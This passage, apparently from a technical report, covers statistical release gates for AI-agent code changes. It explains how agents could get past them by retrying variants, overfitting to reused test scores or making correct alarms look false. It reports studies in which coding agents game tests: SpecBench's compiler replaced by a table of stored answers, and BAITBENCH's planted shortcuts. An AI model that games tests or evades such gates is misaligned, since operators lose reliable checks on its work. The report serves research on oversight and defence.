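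Gandalf's recall also depended on the engineers who used it. They could give more weight to faults that usually indicated a bug and less to noisy ones. When Li and colleagues recomputed decisions from early 2019 without the engineers' weights for new faults, recall fell by 73%.

Engineers could also overrule the system. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update in the canary regions, but the team was sure the faults were unrelated to it, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that it had caused the faults. Such overrides raise the real false-promotion probability. If a gate detects 80% of bad changes and people override one correct alarm in ten, only 72% of bad changes are stopped, and the number of bad promotions in the example rises from 4 to 5.6.

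### Meta's health checks

At Meta, every code and configuration change must pass the Service Health Checker as it rolls out. KL and colleagues explain that a health check consists of a metric, a threshold and the rollout stages at which it applies. The service's owner writes the check once, and at each stage the deployment system fills in which machines have the change and which unchanged machines to compare them with. Fixed limits, such as an error rate below 1%, catch severe faults, while comparisons between the two groups are better at catching slow ones. The system also runs the checks of services that depend on the changed one. If a check fails, most rollouts revert to the previous version, and some pause for an engineer.

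Every day, a program at Meta compares each check's verdicts with what happened afterwards, labels them as right or wrong, and estimates the check's precision and recall. Over one year, better checks and defaults cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures by hand and found that the automatic labels understated the rate by 0.5%.

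This is good evidence about false alarms, but an audit of failed checks can't find a bad change that passed. KL and colleagues publish no recall figures and no count of overrides. Looser thresholds reduce false alarms but let more bad changes through, so the improvement may have come with more missed bad changes, which these numbers don't measure. KL and colleagues recognise this trade-off, and Meta gives owners a tool that replays a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents. The replay shows whether the new check would have caught those incidents, but it can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

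Some of the labels are also indirect. One signal is whether someone retried the same change after a rollback, and a successful retry suggests that the first alarm was false. That inference may be reasonable for human engineers, who seldom repeat a release they believe is broken. But an agent that resubmits a faulty change until it passes would make correct alarms look false, and the owner might then loosen a check that was working.

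### Estimating the misses

When a gate blocks a change, it raises an alarm that someone can investigate. A bad change that gets through looks like any other promotion until someone notices harm and traces it back to that change. That may never happen, because the harm may be too small to count as an incident, or a later update may fix it by accident.

Investigators can also attribute faults to the wrong change, and Gandalf once made this error. An update deleted an important folder, which had no immediate effect. Faults appeared when a later update used the folder, and Gandalf attributed them to the later update. Unless someone corrects the record, the statistics will include a false alarm but no miss.

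Untraced misses make recall look better than it is. Gandalf's 37 correct alarms and 2 known misses give a recall of 95%. If investigators traced only one miss in four, there were 8 misses, and recall was 82%.

Operators can get a better estimate by planting faults. They submit changes with known defects and count how many the gate stops. If it stops 80 out of 100, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. Operators can use this recall to estimate how many real bad changes got through. If the gate blocked 16 in the same period, there were about 16/0.8 = 20 in total, so about 4 got through.

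This calculation assumes real faults are as easy to detect as planted ones. If the gate catches only 40% of real faults, its 16 correct blocks imply 40 bad changes and 24 misses. Uber's trials with an artificial 5% change measured recall for only one uniform shift in one metric. The shop would need to plant the kinds of faults its agents produce, including ones that don't show up as failed orders, such as a missing price check.

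Testing a gate with planted faults doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms, so an operator should also submit unchanged versions, as Uber did. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tested a set of code-weakness detectors on patches with planted defects, but also had to correct one detector that matched harmless import lines, which inflated its count about 150-fold.

The operator can audit a random sample of promoted changes, with reviewers using later logs, complaints and repairs to judge each one. This avoids having to choose realistic faults, but the sample has to be large because bad promotions are rare. If 0.4% are bad, an audit of 1,000 will find about 4. Finding 4 gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 1.0%, which rules out a true rate of 1.6% but not 0.8%.

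A risk score can make audits more efficient. If Meta's score works as well on promoted changes as on proposed ones, 1,000 audits in the riskiest tenth would find about four times as many bad changes as 1,000 random audits. The operator would still have to sample the other nine tenths, where most of the bad changes are, and weight each group's results by its share of all promoted changes.

Barnett's study of merged pull requests automates much of this. For each merged change, it searched the same repository for fixes made within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files, ignoring routine files such as changelogs. This produced a possible fix for 22.9% of agent changes. A language model, checked against human reviewers, then judged whether each fix repaired something the original change had introduced. 4.5% of agent changes had a fix that did, so counting every possible fix would have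 overestimated the share of bad changes about fivefold.

The method misses repairs made in other files, made after 30 days, or included in a change with another label, so the true rate is probably higher than 4.5%. Operators who use it should also inspect a random sample of promotions with no linked fix.

### Do agent-written changes fail more often?

The evidence closest to production comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.52 million code changes submitted there between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools record which code an AI wrote as it is written, so the analysis doesn't rely on guessing this from the finished code. AI-generated C++ failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but engineers reverted it about 0.9 times as often. Reviewers raised nearly twice as many objections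 to AI-generated code that the author had to resolve before submitting, so stricter review may explain some of the lower revert rate.

Reverts also miss gradual harm. Tran and colleagues found that over the year, processor use by mostly AI-written functions grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 for mostly human-written ones. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25. If such an increase comes from many small contributions, each change will pass its canary. The study doesn't separate agents' work from short completions that a programmer accepts while typing.

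Studies of open-source projects distinguish agents from people more clearly, but they measure repairs to merged code, much of which may never have gone through a canary. In the period when both groups were observable, Barnett found verified fixes after 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human ones, an odds ratio of 1.62 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Kraishan used the same collection of pull requests and found that 11.5% of human changes were reverted within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The other three agents did not differ significantly from humans. However, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes of the five agents in Barnett's data.

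Differences in method probably explain part of this conflict. Kraishan counted revert messages on the file that each change had edited most, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work. Barnett's fivefold drop from possible to verified fixes shows how much such errors can matter. Kraishan's figure for Codex also includes thousands of changes from repositories outside the human sample. Barnett's within-repository comparison is therefore the better guide to whether agents and people differ, although its interval is wide.

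Agents did better than humans in two other studies, which used less direct measures. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found that 3.45% of agent patches and 7.40% of human patches contained potential breaking changes, which could stop other code from working. Such changes can be deliberate, and many never cause a failure in production.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the commit (saved edit) that came just before each human bug fix in the same file. The agent Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But this counts only fixes by humans, and in Barnett's data agents made most of the fixes to agent merges. The same paper found that reverts were 34% more common for commits by OpenHands, another agent, than for human ones.

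None of these studies randomly assigned tasks to agents or people, so they can't show whether agent authorship causes more or fewer failures. People may give agents easier tasks or review agents' work differently. The pull requests that Barnett and Kraishan studied date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

Industry surveys report more alarming numbers but offer weaker comparisons. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed in July and August 2026 said their organisation had suffered a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. The 81% comes without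 a comparable figure for human-written code, and it is a poor guide to the rate of failure. Even if only 0.4% of promotions caused an incident, a company that made about 415 promotions in six months would have an 81% chance of at least one.

Other vendors track whole organisations over time. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7% as AI adoption grew, based on two years of records from 22,000 developers. This doesn't show who wrote the changes that failed, and other things may have changed in the same two years. DX's *state of ai impact in engineering q2 report* found that the share of changes that fail had become more volatile, now moving by 3 percentage points in either direction at many organisations, against an industry benchmark of 4%.

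An operator can make a more relevant comparison by recording who wrote each promoted change. If Barnett's ratio of 1.62 applied to the changes reaching the gate in the earlier example, the share of bad promotions would rise from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Detecting that difference with 90% power would require auditing about 14,000 promotions from each group. The share would rise much more, from 0.4% to 1.6%, if the gate's detection rate fell from 80% to 20%.

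The number of commits an agent takes to finish a change is also a warning sign that an operator can see before release. In Barnett's data, among agent changes in the same repository that touched the same number of files, one that took ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix later. Hard tasks may cause both the extra commits and the later faults, but a high commit count is still a reason to examine a change more closely before promoting it.

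## Repeated attempts and long streams of changes

A false-promotion probability is the chance that a bad change passes the gate in a single evaluation. But an agent can submit many versions of the same change, and a busy service promotes new changes every day for years. A gate that is reliable on a single verdict can do badly in both situations.

### Retries and variants

If a gate catches a given kind of bad change 80% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad variants passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. With a non-inferiority gate that has a 2.5% false-promotion probability, the chance is 22% for ten variants and 72% for fifty. To keep the chance at 5% for ten variants, the gate could let each one through only about 0.5% of the time.

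Real attempts are rarely fully independent. A change that breaks every order fails however often the agent resubmits it, and one that removes the price check passes the first time if no metric covers prices. Retries matter most for faults near the limit of what the gate can detect, where chance decides the verdict. Variants are a wider problem because they can get a fault past the gate even when chance plays no part. If the 80% detection rate means that the gate always catches four kinds of fault and never catches a fifth, a rejected change will be rejected every time, but an agent that tries a different repair each time may eventually write the fifth kind.

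Banning retries would keep many harmless changes out of production, because many rejections are false. The non-inferiority gate in the Microsoft example rejects one harmless build in five. If the operator allows one resubmission with fresh data, the gate promotes 96% of harmless builds, but the probability of promoting a build that crashes 10% more often rises from 2.5% to 4.9%. When the code hasn't changed, the operator can do better by keeping the first batch of data. A planned two-look test, which checks the first batch and then both batches combined, promotes about 97% of harmless builds and keeps the false-promotion probability at 2.5%. This doesn't work once the agent edits the code, because the first batch then comes from a different version.

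### What an author can learn from a reused test

A live canary draws new customers each time, so earlier verdicts give no information about which customers the next canary will get. If the shop instead replays a fixed set of recorded orders against every submission, it loses this protection, because each verdict gives some information about those orders.

Suppose an agent has to write a filter that labels orders as honest or fraudulent, and the gate reports its accuracy on 10,000 stored orders. The agent submits 1,000 filters that guess at random. The best of them will score about 51.6% by luck. The agent can get a much higher score by using all the results. It reverses every filter that scored below 50%, then labels each order by majority vote of the 1,000 filters. The combined filter scores about 60% on the stored orders but 50% on new ones.

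Statisticians call an analysis adaptive when later choices depend on earlier results from the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains part of the problem by counting the possible sequences of results. An ordinary test limits the chance of error for a change that was fixed before its author saw any results. Suppose that limit is 0.1%. After ten yes-or-no answers, the author could have seen any of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 sequences and might write a different change after each. Adding the limits for all of these changes gives 1,024 × 0.1%, which is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing.

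The same count shows why returning only a pass or fail verdict is much safer than returning a score. If an author stops at the first pass, the only possible history before the tenth submission is nine failures. Ten submissions then involve only ten possible changes, and the limit is 1%. Each number or explanation that the gate adds to its verdict multiplies the possible histories.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a test set that people can reuse safely. An analyst works on open data and asks whether a result also holds on hidden data. If the two agree, a program called Thresholdout reveals only that they agree. If they don't, it returns a value with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of the results are overfitted, meaning that they hold on the open data but not in general. According to *The Generic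 Holdout* (2018), the allowance for bad hypotheses is much smaller, since it grows only with the square of the set's size. An agent that submits mostly bad changes would use up that allowance first.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses a narrower problem, scoring submissions on the public leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. Its method publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants can't exploit small random differences. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the Ladder's worst-case error scales as (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, while an ordinary leaderboard's grows as √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the worst-case error by 10 on an ordinary leaderboard and by about 1.3 on the Ladder.

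These are worst cases, and people seldom come close to them. When Blum and Hardt ran the Ladder on real submissions from a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting to correct, and the two leaderboards were nearly the same. This is weak reassurance about agents, which can easily submit a thousand variants and use every score. The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts. An operator should therefore count agents that share what they learn as one author.

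### Creep

Suppose 100 changes each slow the shop's checkout by 0.1%, which is within the allowed tolerance. Together they slow it by 1.001<sup>100</sup> − 1, or about 10%. Every gate decision was correct, but each one compared the canary with a fresh copy of the current version, which already contained all the earlier slowdowns.

Wider tolerances and noisy data speed this up. In the Microsoft example, the usual gate promotes 71% of builds that crash 5% more often than the current one, and the non-inferiority gate promotes 29%. If a team submits ten such builds in a row, the usual gate promotes about seven and crashes rise by 41%, while the non-inferiority gate promotes about three and crashes rise by 16%.

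Drug trials have the same problem. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one, approved drugs can get steadily worse, which statisticians call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021) applied the idea to software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update diagnostic models under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues asked which protocols would stop the models from deteriorating.

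Each model in the simulations has a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update is acceptable if it improves one of these without lowering the other by more than five percentage points. In the first simulation, the manufacturer keeps proposing models that lose 2.5 points on one measure and gain 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switch roles each time. Each proposal is acceptable on its own, but two in a row leave both measures lower. In the second simulation, the proposals improve for a while and then alternate between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the approved model at the end of each simulation.

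| Compare each update with | Steady decline | Improvement, then swings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (keep the first model) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved model so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved model allowed creep, in which small losses add up over repeated updates. Comparing with the first model instead stopped creep, but the gate still accepted updates about as good as the first model even after the approved model had become much better. Feng and colleagues therefore compare each update with every approved model, so an update can't be worse than the best version so far by more than the tolerance. This rule slows progress. When every proposal was a real four-point improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole run, compared with 77.1% when updates were compared with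 the last approved model.

Their guarantee assumes that the patient population stays the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that online tests of this kind control their error rate only if all the data come from the same distribution. In one of the earlier simulations, the better model depended on the date, and the rule approved bad models that happened to look good at the time.

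A software company may be unable to run an old version as a baseline. A six-month-old checkout, for example, may not work with today's database. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* allows the operator to replace the reference, but only after a "bridge test" shows that the new reference is worse than the old one by no more than a set tolerance. The total loss since the first reference is then at most the current tolerance for ordinary changes plus the tolerances of all the bridge tests. With a tolerance of 1% for ordinary changes and four bridge tests at 0.5% each, the total loss is at most 3%, however many changes the gate has promoted. This limit holds only if the metric and the mix of users stay the same.

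### A risk budget for the whole stream

A fixed reference limits the combined damage approved changes can do, but not how often the gate makes a statistical error over many tests. To limit these errors, the operator can set a risk budget, which is a total allowed probability of error, and give each test a share.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a gate for self-improving systems on this idea. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test:

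1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data as often as it likes.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the score and the test.
3. It numbers the attempt *k* and reserves a share of the risk budget before it sees any results.
4. It gathers fresh evidence by running both versions on the same newly drawn tasks, and adopts the candidate only if the test passes at the reserved level.
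5. It records the attempt and doesn't refund the share, even if the candidate fails.

With a total budget of 5%, the share for attempt *k* can be 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), successive terms cancel and the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. The chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is therefore at most 5%. This holds even if the system learns from every earlier verdict, because each attempt uses new data and the system can't tailor a frozen candidate to them.

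Later attempts need stronger evidence. If each paired score difference lies between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that the following sample is enough to detect a gain of μ with power 1 − β, where α<sub>*k*</sub> is the share for attempt *k*:

*n* > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α<sub>*k*</sub>) + √log(1/β))²

For a gain of 0.02 (two more successes per hundred tasks) and 90% power, the formula gives:

| Attempt | Allowed chance of error | Sufficient sample |
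|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 202,000 | 126,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 200 billion | 219,000 |

The required sample size grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. The formula also allows for the noisiest possible scores. If the two versions give different results on only 10% of tasks, the usual normal approximation gives a sample size of about 2,600 tasks for the first attempt and 8,100 for the hundredth.

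So a large service could collect enough data, but nobody can trust a test at a significance level of 1 in 200 billion. At that level, a slight dependence between requests or a small logging fault is far more likely than chance to cause a wrong verdict. Azure, with more than 300 deployments a day, would need that level in less than a year.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a small numerical problem, choosing settings for a program that estimates integrals. They simulated 2,000 trajectories, each with 40 proposed changes. When the system accepted any change that did better on eight screening tasks, 76.5% of trajectories contained at least one false acceptance, compared with none when it used the gate. The gate used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone, and the final settings solved 77.7% of tasks instead of 75.8%.

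This result supports confirming candidates on fresh data but provides little evidence about whether the risk budget helps. A simpler gate, which tested every candidate on fresh data at a constant 5% level, also had no false acceptances, used slightly fewer resources and ended with nearly the same score. Under a stricter accuracy requirement, even screening alone made no errors.

In separate synthetic tests, the budget did reduce the share of trajectories with a false acceptance, from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all of the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, which Wu and colleagues count as false because the changes are not improvements. The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gain was small, the gate accepted 0.32 useful changes per trajectory, compared with 1.30 at a constant 5%. The bet used in the test was poor at detecting small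 gains, which made this loss worse.

Wu and colleagues also prove that if the operator never renews the budget, the gate will accept only finitely many changes, even if improvements never run out. The proof holds under conditions that their synthetic tests satisfy. Statisticians call this loss of power alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoid it with a moving window. Their gate limits the expected number of bad approvals in the last 15 periods to 0.2, and each test's share of the budget becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Errors can then accumulate over the years, so Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

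The operator can also limit the share of approvals that are bad, which allows more errors as the number of good changes grows. Methods that do this, called online false discovery rate control, often restore part of the error budget after each approval. Feng and colleagues noticed that a manufacturer could exploit such a rule by alternating between two models, each an acceptable replacement for the other, and regaining budget every time. Their version restores budget only when a model proves better than the previous benchmark.

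### Fresh evidence or a reused test set

Many self-improving agents still use a much simpler rule and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows how badly this can work and proposes a gate that tests each change separately, with no budget across changes.

The agents in the experiments are small Qwen2.5 language models that solve school mathematics problems. Another model proposes edits to the agent's prompt, and the agent tries every edit on the same 40 development problems. PACE compares the old and new prompts using only the problems that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. It makes the same half-stake bet as the gambler in the earlier example and accepts the edit when its wealth reaches 20. A separate set of 120 problems, which the gate never uses, shows whether each accepted edit helped.

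In the controlled runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so the proposed edit that removed it was a large real improvement. The greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and nothing else. That makes ten correct acceptances, five for each of two model sizes, which is modest evidence because it rules out only a false share above 26%. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample did just as well.

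A second set of runs, in which no large improvement was available, gives clearer evidence against the greedy rule. The rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, at least 72% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted one edit in three runs at each of two model sizes and none at the third.

PACE's guarantee is weaker than the one from Wu and colleagues in two ways. It applies to each change separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average, while the risk budget allows a 5% chance of even one. It also assumes that a useless edit is equally likely to win or lose each deciding problem, which may fail when the proposer has learned from those problems. An edit that contains the answers to eight problems the old prompt got wrong would win all eight bets, raise the wealth to 25.6 and pass without improving the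 agent. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this reuse and relies on the experiments instead.

ZayxShawn accepts the weaker guarantee because an agent rarely has a steady supply of new labelled problems and because corrections across tests are too cautious. One such method missed the real improvement completely at the 1% level. The second reason agrees with the synthetic results from Wu and colleagues. ZayxShawn also argues that budget-splitting requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but shares like 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)] don't require this.

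A shortage of fresh data is a good reason to reuse tests in the sandbox but a poor one in production. A live service gets new requests every second, and each canary can use customers who weren't part of any earlier attempt. An operator with enough traffic should therefore base the final decision on fresh data and treat a pass on reused tests as screening.

Drawing new random samples from an old test set does not fully replace collecting new test data. Wu and colleagues tested each attempt at improving an image classifier on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of about 50,000 images. The gate accepted one version that was 11.9 points more accurate. It then rejected another that had gained 0.4 points on the development images but did no better on the random draws. The test is valid only for accuracy on that pool. An agent that had memorised part of the pool would score higher on every new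 sample from it.

### What other gates add

Several recent proposals concern agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that any method that keeps changes based on their measured scores can overfit or make the agent worse at earlier tasks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for held-out regression suites, canary releases and rollback rules. Three other papers work out parts of the statistics.

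Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (first called "Safe Harness"), weigh fixing failures against breaking what already works. Let *Z* be the share of tasks that the agent now fails, and let δ be the largest average change in performance that the gate allows on the rest. Because this whole change could be a loss, the gate requires the gain from failed tasks, averaged over all tasks, to exceed (1 − *Z*)δ. If the agent fails 20% of tasks and δ is 5 percentage points, the gain must exceed 4 points overall, so the new version must solve more than a fifth of the tasks that used to fail.

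This rule blocks all further improvements once the agent's failure rate is low enough. If the agent fails only 4% of tasks, fixing every one gains 4 points, but the rule requires a gain of more than 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points. Cai and colleagues' second rule subtracts the candidate's own measured losses instead of the full allowance, so the gate can accept smaller gains. Even with this rule, evaluation takes more resources as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are small.

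Their experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, shows that a gate can miss many good changes. Three methods proposed 288 changes. On separate audit tasks, 26% to 39% of each method's proposals appeared to meet the target, but the gate approved only 2 of the 288. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, above the required 5, but its lower confidence limit was only 3.8. Later runs on the audit tasks confirmed the improvement. Approving this change would have required more validation data rather than a better proposer, because the gate had only 48 validation tasks in each setting.

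*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends the gate from Wu and colleagues to account for the fact that a change can alter the data on which the operator judges it. For instance, if the shop's agent makes checkout faster, customers may start to order differently. The paper's method, SEA, takes a lower confidence limit on the gain, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, and accepts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance.

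The penalty depends on a sensitivity constant that someone has to know or guess. The distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their averages, so the correction penalises large improvements as well as harmful shifts. The negative tolerance can still let slightly worse changes pass, which makes creep possible again. Sengupta does not prove that the complete loop is safe. The live coding runs provide no evidence that this gate works, because Sengupta left it out of them when it took too long.

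*Evidence-Governed Adoption* adds a check on the evaluator, the program or model that scores each version. An evaluator can score a new version too high, perhaps because of its writing style. To estimate how much the evaluator overstates the gain, the method scores a separate sample with both the evaluator and a trusted reference, such as a panel of people. The gate subtracts an upper limit on this error from the measured gain before accepting or rejecting the new version.

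In a simulation with no real agent, the evaluator added 0.25 to the apparent gain of every candidate, so changes that really lost 0.10 seemed to gain 0.15. Without the correction for this error, the gate accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates. With the correction, it accepted no harmful changes. The corrected gate also rejected about a third of the beneficial changes when each sample had 5,000 observations, but accepted all of them with 20,000. More data from the uncorrected evaluator didn't help, because the error was not random.

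### Improvement and harmlessness

Most of these gates require evidence of improvement. That makes sense for an agent that rewrites itself, since a change with no benefit isn't worth the risk. But most production changes, such as security patches, new log messages or tidier functions, should leave errors and latency as they were. A gate that tests for improvement would block nearly all of these changes, as would a non-inferiority gate with zero tolerance.

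A production gate should therefore use a non-inferiority test for ordinary changes and require improvement only from changes meant to improve a metric. Attempts at the same task can still share a risk budget. If the budget is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the level of the non-inferiority gate in the Microsoft example. The tenth gets 0.045% and needs about 2.2 times as much data as the first for the same power. However often the agent retries, the chance that the gate ever passes a change for that task that is worse by at least the tolerance is at most 5%. Errors still add up across tasks, but the gate doesn't become stricter for everyone else each time one agent fails.

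Because a non-inferiority test allows small losses, the operator also needs to occasionally compare the current version with an older one to detect creep, the accumulation of those losses. This takes far less traffic than detecting each small loss separately. A 10% slowdown is about 100 times as large as a 0.1% slowdown, so detecting it takes about one ten-thousandth as much data. But if the slowdown comes from 100 changes that each passed correctly, undoing any one of them would recover only 0.1%.

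## Evidence that coding agents optimise against their tests

Repeated attempts can get a bad change past a gate by luck, even if the agent ignores how the gate works. An agent can also tailor its code to pass the tests without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Several groups measured this in 2026, often by scoring each program both on tests the agent could run while it worked and on held-out tests.

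### SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 systems from scratch. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations, and the reference program for each task passes both sets of tests, so a correct program would have no gap between its two scores:

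gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The experiments included about 2,000 runs of OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, with models that are now several releases old. In each run, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to build on.

The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under all three search methods. The gap also grew with the length of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000. Length explains only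 about a fifth of the variation, so it does not reliably predict the gap in a single run. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest model scored lower on the held-out tests.

More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew as a run went on. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler that passed about half of the visible tests. A later version was only a table of stored answers to those tests, and the search program selected it because its visible score was higher.

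| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) | What inspection found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 | Can't compile any new program |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | Incomplete, but works on new programs too |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features work alone but not together |
| Compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepts many invalid programs |

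When combined tests were added to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

When almost every program passes the visible tests, a pass carries very little information. If 97% of faulty programs and 99% of sound ones pass, then by the odds formula used earlier for gates, a pass lowers the odds that a program is faulty by only 2%, and the canary has to catch nearly all of the faults.

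### Gaming or weak engineering

Weak engineering also produces gaps between the two scores, although Zhao and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking. If each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others, tests of single features pass 95% of the time and tests that combine five features pass 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 77% of the time. The gap is 18 points without any gaming. Larger systems have more features to combine, so the gap would also grow with size.

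The last row of the table is a real example, a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers used a different test suite, so nobody could have fitted it to SpecBench's visible tests. Its gap comes almost entirely from invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, which the developers' suite never tested. Zhao and colleagues also count this as reward hacking. A simpler explanation is that the tests left something out and neither the model nor its supervisors checked for it.

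The gap can mislead in other ways. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero. If further work raises a program's visible score from 60% to 100% and its held-out score from 30% to 50%, the gap grows from 30 points to 50 even though the program has improved.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure, which the database also had, was that features worked only in isolation. The researchers don't regard this failure as deliberate.

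Results from newer models also suggest that much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores does not come from deliberate cheating. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 long engineering tasks scored on qualities such as speed, cost and accuracy. On average, models scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they could test against. Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 trials, and penalties for intentional cheating changed only eight scores. The audit would not have penalised an agent for tuning its program too closely to the visible cases, so some of the 18 points may still come from overfitting. Even so, an agent that chose the best of its eight attempts by visible score would still get about half of the improvement available from choosing by hidden score.

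*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) looks more closely at why agents fail. Each of its 69 tasks is a series of requests in which the agent keeps building on its own code. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, often with more than an hour left. One agent wrote a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating boxes wrong. Two of the public tests covered floating boxes, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. Steps that agents reported as complete, without naming any shortcoming, still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. This looks more like misplaced trust in a few tests than like gaming them.

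Researchers can identify gaming with more confidence by planting a shortcut and checking which agents take it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with planted shortcuts. In one, records from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. This raises the public score but fails on held-out data, where every source is new. AI judges classified 57% of all runs as reward hacking. On the tasks with numerical predictions, the typical error was about 1.0 higher on held-out data in those runs and 0.01 higher in the rest. The judges could see the held-out scores, so this difference partly reflects how they labelled the runs. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate of reward hacking by only six percentage points.

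A very large gap is therefore a reason to look for gaming, but it isn't proof. The SQL database had a 65-point gap without any apparent intent to cheat.

A production gate may catch most accidental mistakes but far fewer of the faults that remain after an agent has optimised against the gate's results.

### Passing by illegitimate routes

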